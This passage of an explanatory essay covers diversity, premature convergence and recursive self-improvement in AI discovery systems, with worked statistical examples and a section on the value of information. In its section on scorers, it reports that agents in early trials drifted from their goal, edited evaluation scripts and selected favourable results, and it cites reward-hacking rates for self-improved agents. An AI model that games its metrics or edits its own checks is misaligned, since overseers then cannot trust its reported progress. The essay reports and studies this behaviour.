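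HypoEvolve has no islands, archive or reward for novelty. Tournament selection alone would fill its population of six with copies of one candidate in a little over three generations, so the run stops at about the point where lost variety would begin to matter. HypoEvolve still outscored six other methods on a measure of how specifically the cancer's cells depend on the gene a drug targets. It averaged 0.171, against 0.115 for the next best method and 0.039 for a single prompt.

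Variety may not explain this success. Liu and colleagues disabled the combining step, the revising step, and then both. None of these changes made a significant difference on either measure, nor did enlarging the population to ten. Those tests covered only eight cancer types, so they could have missed a moderate effect. In a larger test, choosing parents by rank instead of at random improved the average and the weakest hypotheses in the population, but not the best one.

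Whether HypoEvolve's varied search did better than a control with no variety depended on the measure. For the control, Liu and colleagues picked one drug using seven cancers and proposed it for each of 27 others. The control scored 0.48 against HypoEvolve's 0.43 on their second measure, the strength of recorded evidence linking a drug's targets to the cancer. HypoEvolve scored higher on the first measure, which gives less credit for targets that matter in every cancer.

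### Do the elaborate designs earn their cost?

Most tests of islands and archives compare a few runs of a complete system, and chance differences between runs can be large. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, therefore ran a much bigger comparison, with 30 search designs and more than 3.1 million LLM outputs. It covered 12 combinations of four models and three mathematical problems. Their baseline always edits the best program found so far, so it switches to a better program as soon as it finds one.

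Gupta and colleagues then added the components of OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, one at a time. The complete version, with islands and an archive, ranked last, beating the baseline on most of the 12 combinations in only 3% of resampled comparisons. The top design made one small change to the baseline, choosing the program to edit at random from the whole history 20% of the time. It beat the baseline on most combinations in 91% of comparisons, but this advantage was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of designs tested. The largest model, with 120 billion parameters, was far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the ranking may differ for those.

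Simpler methods can also compete. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) asked an LLM for many independent programs and kept the best. With a budget of $20 per problem, this matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, a full evolutionary system, on four of nine mathematical problems. A second version, which also showed the LLM a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of score, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. Neither version selects by score during the search, so early high-scoring programs can't take over. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may have affected the comparison.

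Evidence conflicts on whether variety helps research agents. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) studied agents on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. According to a summary of the paper, agents whose initial ideas were more varied did better across 11,000 runs, and prompts that reduced the variety lowered performance. The second result is stronger evidence because it comes from an intervention and not just a correlation.

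*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, all with the same LLM and the same tools for editing and running code. The number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried had almost no relation to its final result (rank correlation 0.01). A greedy agent that kept only strict improvements scored 0.192, almost the same as the best tree search (0.193). An earlier *FML-bench* paper (2025), with eight tasks, had favoured broad exploration.

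These findings may be compatible. Varied initial ideas protect an agent whose first idea turns out to be unworkable, a benefit mentioned in the summary of Audran-Reiss and colleagues' work. Once an agent has found a productive direction, trying unrelated solutions takes steps away from making improvements. Zou and colleagues found that the greedy agent ranked first on tasks where small changes often helped, and sixth of seven on tasks where they rarely did. Their own agent, which started greedily and branched out when progress stalled, had the highest average of the seven, 0.208.

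Gupta and colleagues also had their best results with a method that adapts during the search. It starts 12 runs with different designs and cuts them to five, then two, then one as the budget runs down. It averaged 85.8%, against 84.4% for the baseline with the same total budget. But dropping a run because of its early results is also a way of settling early. After a tenth of a run, the rank correlation between current and final scores was between 0 and 0.47, so a cut at that point would often have removed the best run. Halfway through, the correlation was at least 0.65 for every combination, and cuts were much safer.

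### Raileanu's argument that research agents plateau

Roberta Raileanu, who leads the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2026 talk that research agents improve early and then stall, while human experts on the same problems keep improving. In *MLGym* (2025), which she co-wrote, leading models usually beat the given baselines by finding better settings, but did not produce new algorithms.

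Raileanu's explanation, as Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) reports it, is that a search that optimises for a fixed target misses the stepping stones to something better. Engineers developed the vacuum tube to amplify radio signals, and it later made electronic computers possible. Someone who set out in the 1800s to build a computer by improving the abacus would have had no reason to work on vacuum tubes. Raileanu therefore wants discovery systems to reward novelty, diversity and interestingness as well as performance.

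Some recent results fit the plateau. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes an agent whose average percentile rank in machine-learning competitions rose from 81.5% after 24 hours to 83.1% after 72 hours, although gains are harder to make near the top of the scale. The argument fits mathematics less well, since AI systems produced original proofs there in 2026. This fits Raileanu's broader view that search works well when a reliable signal of progress exists.

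No such signal exists for interestingness, and her stopgap is to have an LLM judge what people would find interesting. Those judgments may be unreliable. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether automated judges could predict which of two ideas a scientist had rated as more novel. The judges did about as well as guessing, and an LLM that could search the literature was right 43% of the time. A model they trained on scientists' ratings reached 69% in biology, so the signal may be learnable, but the judges without that training would have rewarded novelty almost at random.

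### Can scientists share too much?

A scientific community runs many searches at once, and its members read one another's results. Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) models this with simulated scientists who choose between two methods of unknown quality. Each starts with random beliefs, uses the method that looks better, and updates on her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. In a complete network everyone sees every result, while in a cycle each scientist sees only her own results and those of two neighbours. Complete networks settled faster, but cycles settled on the better method more often.

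An example with ten laboratories shows how this can happen. Each tests the 70% method, which a lone laboratory abandons in 43% of runs. If they never communicate, the probability that all ten abandon it is (3/7)¹⁰, or about 1 in 4,800. If they instead run one trial each, pool the results, and all follow the same rule on the pooled record, they abandon the method together in about 6% of runs. Pooling lowers each laboratory's risk from 43% to 6%, but when the pooled results are misleading, no laboratory is left to discover the mistake. Complete isolation is no solution either, because about four of the ten would keep using the worse method without hearing of the others' success.

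The community does best when its members disagree for a while and then compare results, so Zollman calls the useful kind of diversity "transient". In his simulations, stubborn initial beliefs could delay agreement as effectively as limited communication, but combining the two delayed agreement too long.

Zollman uses research on peptic ulcers as a historical example. From the nineteenth century, some physicians suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, while others blamed excess acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist E. D. Palmer published a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. He found no bacteria in the stomach lining and concluded that earlier researchers had seen contamination. Most work on a bacterial cause then stopped. In the early 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*, which causes a large share of ulcers. Zollman suggests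 that if Palmer's result had reached fewer people, some researchers might have kept looking for bacteria.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied the settings of this kind of model and found that sharing less helps only in a narrow range of hard problems, with few scientists, few trials and two nearly equal methods. In Zollman's simulations, the methods' success rates differed by 0.001, while the sampling error in a round of 1,000 trials is about 0.016. On easier problems, complete networks are about as reliable as sparse ones, and faster.

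The ten laboratories behave in the same way. If each runs ten trials before pooling, the combined 100 trials mislead them in only about one in 100,000 runs, so isolation would prevent almost no further errors. Nobody has measured where ulcer research in 1954 stood on these scales, so the model shows only that wide sharing could have delayed the discovery.

Designers of AI systems now face the same choice about sharing. In Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues' *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025), LLM agents analyse cancer data, review one another's reports and put the best-rated ones in an archive they can all search. To keep the agents from converging too quickly, the system gives them different expertise and attitudes to risk. But the underlying LLM wrote the instructions that create these differences, so the agents may still share its blind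 spots.

Repeated rounds of discussion or revision can also reduce variety. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) notes that groups of LLM agents can converge prematurely because of how their interactions are organised. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) tested an agent that repeatedly revised product ideas to make them bolder. Its ideas became much more alike, scoring 0.58 for diversity, compared with 0.74 when people chose the problem and the AI proposed the solution. People working without AI produced the most varied ideas.

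### How similar are AI models' ideas?

If different LLMs propose similar ideas, running several of them adds less variety than you would expect from their number. Bao and colleagues had 26 LLMs propose hypotheses for the research questions in recent preprints. They invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints to rate the hypotheses, and the 6,749 who took part judged ideas based on their own papers.

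Models that answer without a reasoning stage proposed very similar hypotheses. Reasoning models differed more from one another, from the simpler models and from the human scientists. Models from the same company were no more alike than models from different companies, so using models from several companies may add little variety. All 26 models proposed *null hypotheses*, which state that something has no effect, less often than the scientists, who rarely proposed them either. Bao and colleagues suspect that this reflects the literature the models learned from, where negative results are scarce.

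The scientists' preferences could narrow research further. They were more willing to adopt AI ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated those ideas less novel. A laboratory that picks its favourites from many AI-generated ideas may therefore discard much of their variety.

### Is AI narrowing science?

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, looked for a narrowing of research topics across about 41 million papers. They used one language model to identify papers that relied on AI and another to place each paper in a space where similar papers lie close together. In samples of equal size, the AI-assisted papers were spread about 5% less widely than the others. Scientists who used AI published more, were cited more and led projects earlier.

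This correlation could have other causes. AI methods need large datasets, so scientists use them most on topics where such datasets exist, and those papers might have clustered even without AI. Comparing papers within the same field reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because data are also unevenly spread within fields. Science's total coverage could also stay the same or grow despite the narrower range of AI-assisted papers, if scientists write them in addition to their other work. As Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* points out, Hao and colleagues measured the use of AI as a research tool, mostly for analysing data, so their result is not about LLMs that propose ideas.

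Bao and colleagues found that the share of papers in medicine and social science reporting no null results had been falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and began to rise afterward. The timing fits an effect of LLMs, but medical research was also moving away from the pandemic in those years, which could have changed what researchers studied and reported.

Experiments give stronger evidence of cause, but so far they have used tasks far from science. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* cites a study by Doshi and Hauser (2024), who gave some writers access to AI-generated ideas. Those writers' stories were rated more creative but were more similar to one another. A comparable test in science would give randomly chosen laboratories access to an AI system and compare the range of questions they study with the range studied by laboratories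 without access. Without such a test, it is reasonable to worry that AI narrows research topics, because the mechanism is plausible, but the size of its contribution is unknown.

### What variety cannot supply

Running varied searches can help when one search misses a better answer, because another may find it. If the right hypothesis is missing, varied searches help only if at least one of them can propose it. One of Gideoni and colleagues' nine problems was an inequality where lower values are better, and every search method improved the best known value only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then reformulated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions. With the same budget, every method reached 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large. People had to make that change because none of the systems could alter the space it was searching.

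When the data can't distinguish between candidate formulas, varied searches can reveal the problem but not solve it. In the toy case with measurements only at x = 0 and x = 1, different searches might return y = x, y = x² and y = x³, all with zero error. Their disagreement would reveal uncertainty that a single search would not. But if they all happened to return y = x, their agreement would not be evidence for that formula.

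The ulcer case involved a measurement problem as well as a social one. Palmer used a standard stain that shows *Helicobacter pylori* poorly, so other researchers could have re-examined his slides with many different hypotheses and still missed it. Warren used a silver stain, which made the bacteria easy to see. Silver stains were already available in 1954, and earlier researchers had seen bacteria with them. Varying how the tissue was prepared would have helped, and a discovery system gains nothing comparable from running more searches on one set of images.

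## What changes when AI research is used to improve the AI researcher?

In *recursive research automation*, the output of one round of research, such as code, training data, a model or an agent design, becomes part of the researcher in the next. If a discovery system settles too early on a design for such a researcher, the design's weaknesses can carry over into later rounds, whereas settling too early in a study of proteins or planets affects only one answer. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 produced real improvements through recursive research automation, but in some of them more than half of the measured gain did not appear on other tests.

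Most published systems change only part of the researcher. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and separates systems that improve against a fixed outside scorer from systems that also change the criteria or mechanisms of improvement. Nearly all the papers are about the first kind. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) applies the idea of self-improvement to a whole research organisation, including its human staff, so a company whose engineers use its current model to build the next one also counts as self-improving.

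### Selecting on a fixed benchmark

Suppose 100 versions of an agent have true qualities that are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each version's benchmark score is its true quality plus an error, also with standard deviation 1, because the benchmark's questions happen to suit some versions better than others. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so the winner's expected true quality is half its score, about 1.77.

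Rerunning the same benchmark gives 3.55 again, because the questions still suit the winner. A fresh benchmark with independent errors gives 1.77 on average. The winner is much better than a typical version, but the first benchmark made the gain look twice as large as it was. If the developers had averaged four independent benchmarks, the error would have been half as large and the winner's expected quality would have been 2.24.

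The inflated score does more harm when the winner becomes the incumbent for the next round. If a new version has a true quality of 2.5, it is well above the incumbent's expected 1.77, but it has only a 15% chance of beating the incumbent's inflated score of 3.55 and replacing it. If both versions were scored on a fresh test, the new one would win about 68% of the time.

Selection also becomes less reliable as the large improvements run out. If the versions' true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.5 and the benchmark's error stays at 1, the winner scores 2.80 but has an expected quality of 0.56, so four fifths of its apparent advantage is error.

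### Small experiments and old judgement

Training a large model is expensive, so an automated researcher usually tries its ideas on small ones. The ideas' ranking can change with model size. Suppose method A reaches a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 2 + 1/√C and method B reaches 1.8 + 1.4/√C, where C is the computing power used, in units of one small experiment. At C = 1, A looks better, with a loss of 3.0 against 3.2. The two are equal at C = 4, and B is better at C = 100, with a loss of 1.94 against 2.10. A system that runs only small experiments rejects B, and if later agents learn from its records, they will conclude that B doesn't work.

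Past research also shapes which ideas a system tries. An LLM's training data covers popular methods far more than neglected ones, and a judge trained on researchers' ratings learns their preferences along with their expertise. A judge trained on machine-learning papers from around 2000 would probably have given neural networks low marks, since most of the field then preferred other methods. Better benchmarks can't fully correct this because, as Chen and colleagues point out, someone or something has to choose what is worth evaluating before any scorer can be applied.

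### Training on a model's own output

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained on the output of earlier models lose variety from one generation to the next, an effect called *model collapse*. Variety disappears in much the same way as values did in Baker's genetic algorithm. Suppose one document in a training set of 1,000 contains a certain fact, and a model that learns these frequencies exactly writes 1,000 new documents. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the fact, so there is a 37% chance that none does. If none does, a model trained only on the new documents can never produce the fact. After ten generations, the chance that the fact has disappeared is about 84%.

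The standard reply is that developers keep their real data. Researchers therefore distinguish *replacement*, as in this example, from *accumulation*, a distinction that *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) takes from the research on collapse. If each generation adds its 1,000 documents to the existing ones, the original document remains and the fact can't disappear. The fact's share of the documents still drifts at random, but each new batch tends to shift it less because the batch is a smaller part of the total. The variance of that share never exceeds about two thirds of what replacement adds in a single generation. Adding new real documents reduces the drift further.

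*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes collapse as a problem that persists at scale and that even small amounts of synthetic data can cause. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since synthetic data can make additional training less useful without destroying variety. But the 2024 warning has been a poor forecast for leading models. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list AI-generated training data as one way AI could speed up its own development, and think this is plausibly already happening.

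Developers can also filter a model's output before training on it, for example by keeping only programs that pass their tests. The filter adds information the model didn't have, but it also determines what the next model learns. Chen and colleagues find that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they can't.

### Eight days of self-improvement

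*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the company Weco AI tested the full loop, with one agent repeatedly rewriting the code of a research agent. The research agent worked on tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and agent engineering, with a fixed dollar budget for each task. It could see a public score while it worked, but a rewrite replaced the current version only if it improved a private grade, calculated on data the agent never saw. The underlying LLMs stayed the same throughout.

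In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, the result of two years of human work, scored 0.749. Two more complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The winners had been selected by their private grade, so Srikanth and colleagues also tested them on four benchmarks not used in the run. These covered programming contests (ALE-Bench), machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench), the core of a weather model (WeatherBench 2) and research code (FML-Bench).

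| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0% |
| Incumbent from step 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7% |
| Incumbent from step 85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9% |
| Human-built agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6% |

The improvement over the starting agent is real and extends to weather modelling, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. The comparison with the human-built agent is more mixed, with a clear win on ALE-Bench and a tie on FML-Bench. The system accepted two more rewrites after step 47, but they produced a clear gain on only one of the four outside benchmarks, ALE-Bench. The later rewrites may have helped mainly with contest-like tasks, or part of the higher grade may be due to selection error.

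Keeping the private grade separate mattered because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public score, so a system that selected on that score would often have chosen wrongly. The private grade was noisy too. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, and the seven accepted rewrites gained an average of only about 0.011. They warn that a rewrite accepted by mistake becomes the starting point for everything after it, so one noisy comparison can derail the search.

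The system made several changes to the agent, including one that remedied premature convergence. The starting agent always built on its best solution. The final agent divided its effort among five strategies, and every five steps it reworked its best solution using a different strategy. The outer loop, which chose between agents, remained greedy throughout.

The final agent also inherited code of doubtful value. One accepted rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution because of a lucky high score, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the outside benchmarks, it never changed a choice. They can't say which of the agent's components help and which are leftovers.

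For improvement to compound, a better research agent also has to be better at improving research agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by having the incumbent from step 47 do the rewriting and comparing it with the human-built agent in the same role. After three runs of 50 steps each, the average grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The new agent showed no obvious disadvantage, but three runs are too few to show whether it was any better.

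### Keeping the ancestors

The Darwin Gödel Machine gives clearer evidence on that question, and on the danger of always starting from the current best version. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change helps. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a benchmark. A coding agent edits its own code, and every version that can still edit code goes into an archive. Better versions are more likely to be chosen for further editing, especially if few versions have been made from them, but any version in the archive can be chosen.

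After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software repositories, up from 20.0%. The researchers also ran three restricted versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (several programming languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
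| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive the system hardly improved, but that version had to continue from its latest edit even when the edit had made it worse. A version that always edited the best agent so far is a fairer comparison, and it still scored about ten points lower than the system with the archive. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents, so a system that edited only its best agent would not have built on either of them.

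The full system also scored 11 points higher on SWE-bench than the version in which the original agent made every edit, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making improvements. The table has one result for each version, and a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, much less than its lead over the restricted versions.

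Some of what the system learned was specific to the model it ran on. The agent that evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini added just over one point each to the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the agent that evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%, a larger gain than it gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents stayed fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the design so that the system can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes.

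### Five hundred rounds of the same idea

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler, widely copied design in which an LLM edits a training script, runs it for up to five minutes and keeps the edit if the result improves. The study used Claude Opus 4.7 on four tasks: training a small language model from scratch, teaching one to follow instructions, teaching one to solve mathematics problems, and improving a prompt program.

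Over 500 rounds, the text of the edits stayed as varied as at the start, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50% to 70%. A monitor that compared only the text would have missed this decline. In the first task, the early edits changed the model's architecture, data and optimiser. By round 200, 74% of accepted edits adjusted the learning-rate schedule or the optimiser's settings. In one run, the agent raised the number of warm-up steps from 200 to 240 at round 257, then lowered it to 220 at round 289.

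He and colleagues identify three causes that reinforce one another. The LLM proposes familiar kinds of edit most often. Small adjustments are more likely to pass the acceptance test, since bold changes often make results worse at first. The accepted edits then go into the prompt for the next round, which leads the LLM to propose similar ones. Making the LLM's choices more random hardly helped.

They measured the gains after 300 rounds on the metric the loop optimised and on related tests not used in the loop. They also ran a control that picked edits at random from those the LLM had proposed in the first round. The second number in each cell below is the gain multiplied by the share that He and colleagues found to carry over. The first row shows a reduction in loss, and the others show gains in percentage points.

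| Task | Ordinary loop: own metric → outside tests | Random edits | Loop with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 0.142 → 0.058 | 0.073 → 0.057 | 0.139 → 0.108 |
| Following instructions | 8.9 → 4.1 | 4.1 → 3.3 | 8.8 → 7.0 |
| Mathematics | 11.7 → 4.4 | 5.6 → 4.1 | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| Prompt program | 9.4 → 4.6 | 5.0 → 4.0 | 9.3 → 7.6 |

The ordinary loop's gains on its own metric were 2.0 to 2.6 times its gains on outside tests. Some gap is expected because a point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another. But the random edits kept 74% to 81% of their gains on the same outside tests, so the difference between tests explains only part of the gap. The ordinary loop gained about twice as much as the random edits on its own metric, but its lead on the outside tests was small, and close to zero in the first task.

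The safeguards favoured neglected kinds of edit and rejected proposals too similar to recent ones. Every ten rounds, the system also checked its progress on a separate test and went back to an earlier version if the gap had grown too large. On final tests that no part of the system had read, the share of the gain that carried over rose from 41% to 74%. The separate test alone improved that share but barely increased variety, while the two rules about edits improved both.

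These were small models and short runs. Larger systems might behave differently, although an extension to 1,000 rounds made the narrowing worse.

### Progress is speeding up

Progress has sped up at the companies that use AI most heavily in their research, which suggests that inherited mistakes are not crippling. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* compares two consecutive two-year periods and finds that the best score on an index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the second. Progress also accelerated by 40% in October 2024 on a measure of how long a task AI agents can complete, which is tracked by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

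AI has also taken over more of the work at these companies. Chen and colleagues cite an Anthropic essay reporting that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, although choosing which problems matter remained a bottleneck. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets out the company's aim of building an automated AI researcher.

The share of the acceleration that comes from AI improving AI is less certain. METR (2026) noted in July that estimates of the speed-up from AI ranged from about twofold to fourfold, but came from researchers' own reports. Anthropic had reported an eightfold increase in merged lines of code, which METR considers difficult to translate into research productivity. Progress can also accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, when AI agents could still do little research unaided.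 That acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

Burtsev gives a condition for improvement to feed on itself:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a small gain in capability raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that effect that remains after testing and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. In the simplest case, if R is 0.75, an extra improvement leads to another three quarters as large in the next development cycle, then to one about half the original size, and the effect fades. If R is above 1, the effect grows. More computing power or staff can speed up research without changing R, so fast progress alone doesn't show that R has passed 1.

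### Getting better at what is measured

Successive versions of an AI researcher can improve rapidly and still inherit weaknesses that nobody measures. Suppose each round chooses the best of 100 versions on a quality that the developers measure perfectly, so that quality rises by 2.51 standard deviations per round. A second, unmeasured quality that has a correlation of r with the first changes by 2.51 × r standard deviations per round on average. If r is zero, it doesn't change. If r is −0.3, it falls by 0.75 per round. After ten rounds, a chart of the measured quality would show a rise of 25 standard deviations but not the fall of 7.5 in the unmeasured one.

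The correlation can also be positive. Srikanth and colleagues gave their agents a task outside the selection set, writing code to make graphics processors faster, and counted how often the speed-up disappeared or the code crashed when used to train a real model. They treat such cases as *reward hacking*, raising the score without achieving its purpose. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, although the run did not select for this.

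Other evidence is less reassuring. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that allows five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, possibly because recent training has not focused on such conditions. In Zhang and Li's tests with edited biology data, the Claude model whose answers depended most on the evidence was also the least accurate, so a developer selecting for accuracy would have rejected it.

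### Can a system improve its own scorer?

If a fixed scorer has blind spots, a system could revise the scorer as it learns. Zhang and colleagues, whose archive of 414 puzzle-solving programs appeared earlier, built a system that does this. An LLM wrote 42 formulas for judging the programs. The system ranks every program by every formula and gives each formula a weight of

max(τ, 0) × 0.9ᵃ

where τ is the formula's median rank correlation with the others and a is its age in rounds. A formula that disagrees with most of the others gets no weight, and older formulas gradually lose influence. Another LLM agent reviews the formulas and can raise or lower their weights.

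The revised ranking avoided at least one mistake. The original, expert-written formula had ranked the barely tested program second. The revised ranking placed it 172nd, because many of the newer formulas gave credit for large puzzles that a program had solved.

However, revising the scorer did not clearly produce better programs. Zhang and colleagues measured each search by the largest puzzle size at which its program solved more than half of the puzzles. All the searches started from a program that managed 453 variables. Two runs with the expert's fixed formula reached 2,560 and 640, while the system that revised its formula reached 1,280, or 905 without the reviewing agent. The two fixed-formula runs differed more from each other than from the revising system, so the results don't establish which approach is better. The fastest program on large puzzles came from the fixed formula.

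Agreement between formulas is also weak evidence that they are right. The same LLM wrote nearly all of them and also runs the reviewing agent. If most of the formulas share a mistake, the weighting favors the formulas that contain it. A fresh test from outside the system, like the ones He and colleagues used, doesn't have this weakness, at least until the system starts using it for selection.

Letting a system change its scorer also gives it a way to cheat. One rewrite in Weco's run usefully repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever any test case failed. But in early trials with fewer restrictions, Zhang and colleagues saw their agents drift from the goal, edit the evaluation scripts and select favourable results, so they gave each agent a fixed role and limited what it could change.

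## How can the worth of an experiment be calculated before it is run?

An experiment is worth running if some possible result would lead to a better decision and the expected improvement exceeds the cost. A discovery system can calculate that improvement in advance from the probabilities it assigns to its hypotheses. The calculation is sound when those hypotheses include the right one and the system has correct figures for the accuracy of its instruments. Even then, a system that considers one test at a time can undervalue weak tests and settle on a hypothesis too early. If the right hypothesis is missing, the calculation doesn't account for an instrument's ability to reveal it.

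### Perfect and imperfect tests

Suppose hypothesis A has a probability of 0.8 and hypothesis B a probability of 0.2, and the system must report one of them. A right answer is worth 100 and a wrong one is worth nothing, so reporting A now has an expected worth of 80. A test that always identified the true hypothesis would raise this to 100. The difference of 20 is the *value of perfect information*, and no test of A against B can be worth more than that.

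For an imperfect test, the system finds its best answer after each possible result y and averages over the results:

value of the test = Σ P(y) × maxₐ U(a | y) − maxₐ U(a)

U(a) is the expected worth of answer a now, U(a | y) is its expected worth after result y, and maxₐ is the highest value across all answers. *Optimal design of observational studies* (2016) describes the value of information as the most a rational decision-maker should pay for the data.

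A test might point to the true hypothesis 90% of the time, whether that is A or B. The probability that it points to B is 0.26. That result would raise B's probability from 0.2 to 0.69, so the system would change its answer from A to B. If the test points to A, the system keeps its answer. The system's final answer therefore always matches the test result and is right 90% of the time, which makes the test worth 10.

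A test that is right 70% of the time can lower the probability of A only to 0.63, so the system would report A after either result and the test is worth nothing. In this example, a test with accuracy q is worth 100 × (q − 0.8) when q is above 0.8, and nothing when q is between 0.5 and 0.8.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected quality of a decision. Janina Hosiasson published a forerunner of his argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had already sketched one in an unpublished note (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

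Schwarz sets out the proof in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. A system that answers without looking at the result has to give the same answer whatever the result is, while a system that looks first can choose the best answer for each result. With the 90% test, always reporting A earns 72 from the cases where the test points to A and 8 from the cases where it points to B. A system that looks first also earns the 72, but it reports B when the test points to B and earns 18 instead of 8. In general, the average outcome from choosing the best answer for each result can't be lower than the best average outcome from a single fixed answer.

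The proof assumes that the system updates by Bayes' rule and then picks the best option, and that the observation costs nothing and does not change what the options are worth. The last assumption can fail. Schwarz gives the example of a crime novel, which is less enjoyable to a reader who knows the villain's name. A held-out benchmark similarly loses much of its use once developers have selected on it. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that the theorem also fails for some decision-makers who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

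For discovery systems, the theorem's most important limitation is that it uses the system's own probabilities. Suppose the system's settings list the 70%-accurate test as 90% accurate. The system calculates that the test is worth 10 and switches to B whenever the test favors B. It is then right 70% of the time, so the free evidence has lowered its expected score from 80 to 70.

### Two weak tests together

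Suppose the system can run two 70% tests whose errors are independent. The probability that B is true and both tests point to it is 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.098. The probability that A is true and both tests point to B is 0.8 × 0.3² = 0.072. B is therefore the better answer when both tests point to it, and switching from A to B gains 100 × (0.098 − 0.072) = 2.6. Any other pair of results leaves A ahead, so the two tests are worth 2.6 together, although either one alone is worth nothing.

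A system that looks only one step ahead values the first test at zero, so it runs no tests and reports A. But if each test reduces the payoff by 1, the best plan is to keep testing until A leads by two results or B leads by six. This takes 6.2 tests on average and gives the right answer 95.9% of the time. The average payoff, after deducting the tests, is just under 90, compared with 80 without testing.

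Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the value of information starts out flat, so a very small amount adds nothing. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) notes that buyers will therefore not purchase small quantities. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) gives a simple reason. When there are only a few possible answers, each is best over a range of beliefs, and evidence that keeps the belief inside that range does not change which answer is best.

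The result depends on the system already favouring one answer. If A and B each had a probability of 0.5, any test better than chance would have some value, and the 70% test would be worth 20. A system that already strongly favours one answer is therefore most likely to reject useful weak tests.

### When to stop testing

In the 1940s Abraham Wald devised a rule for deciding after each result whether to continue, the *sequential probability ratio test*. The system tracks the likelihood ratio

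L = P(all results so far | B) / P(all results so far | A)

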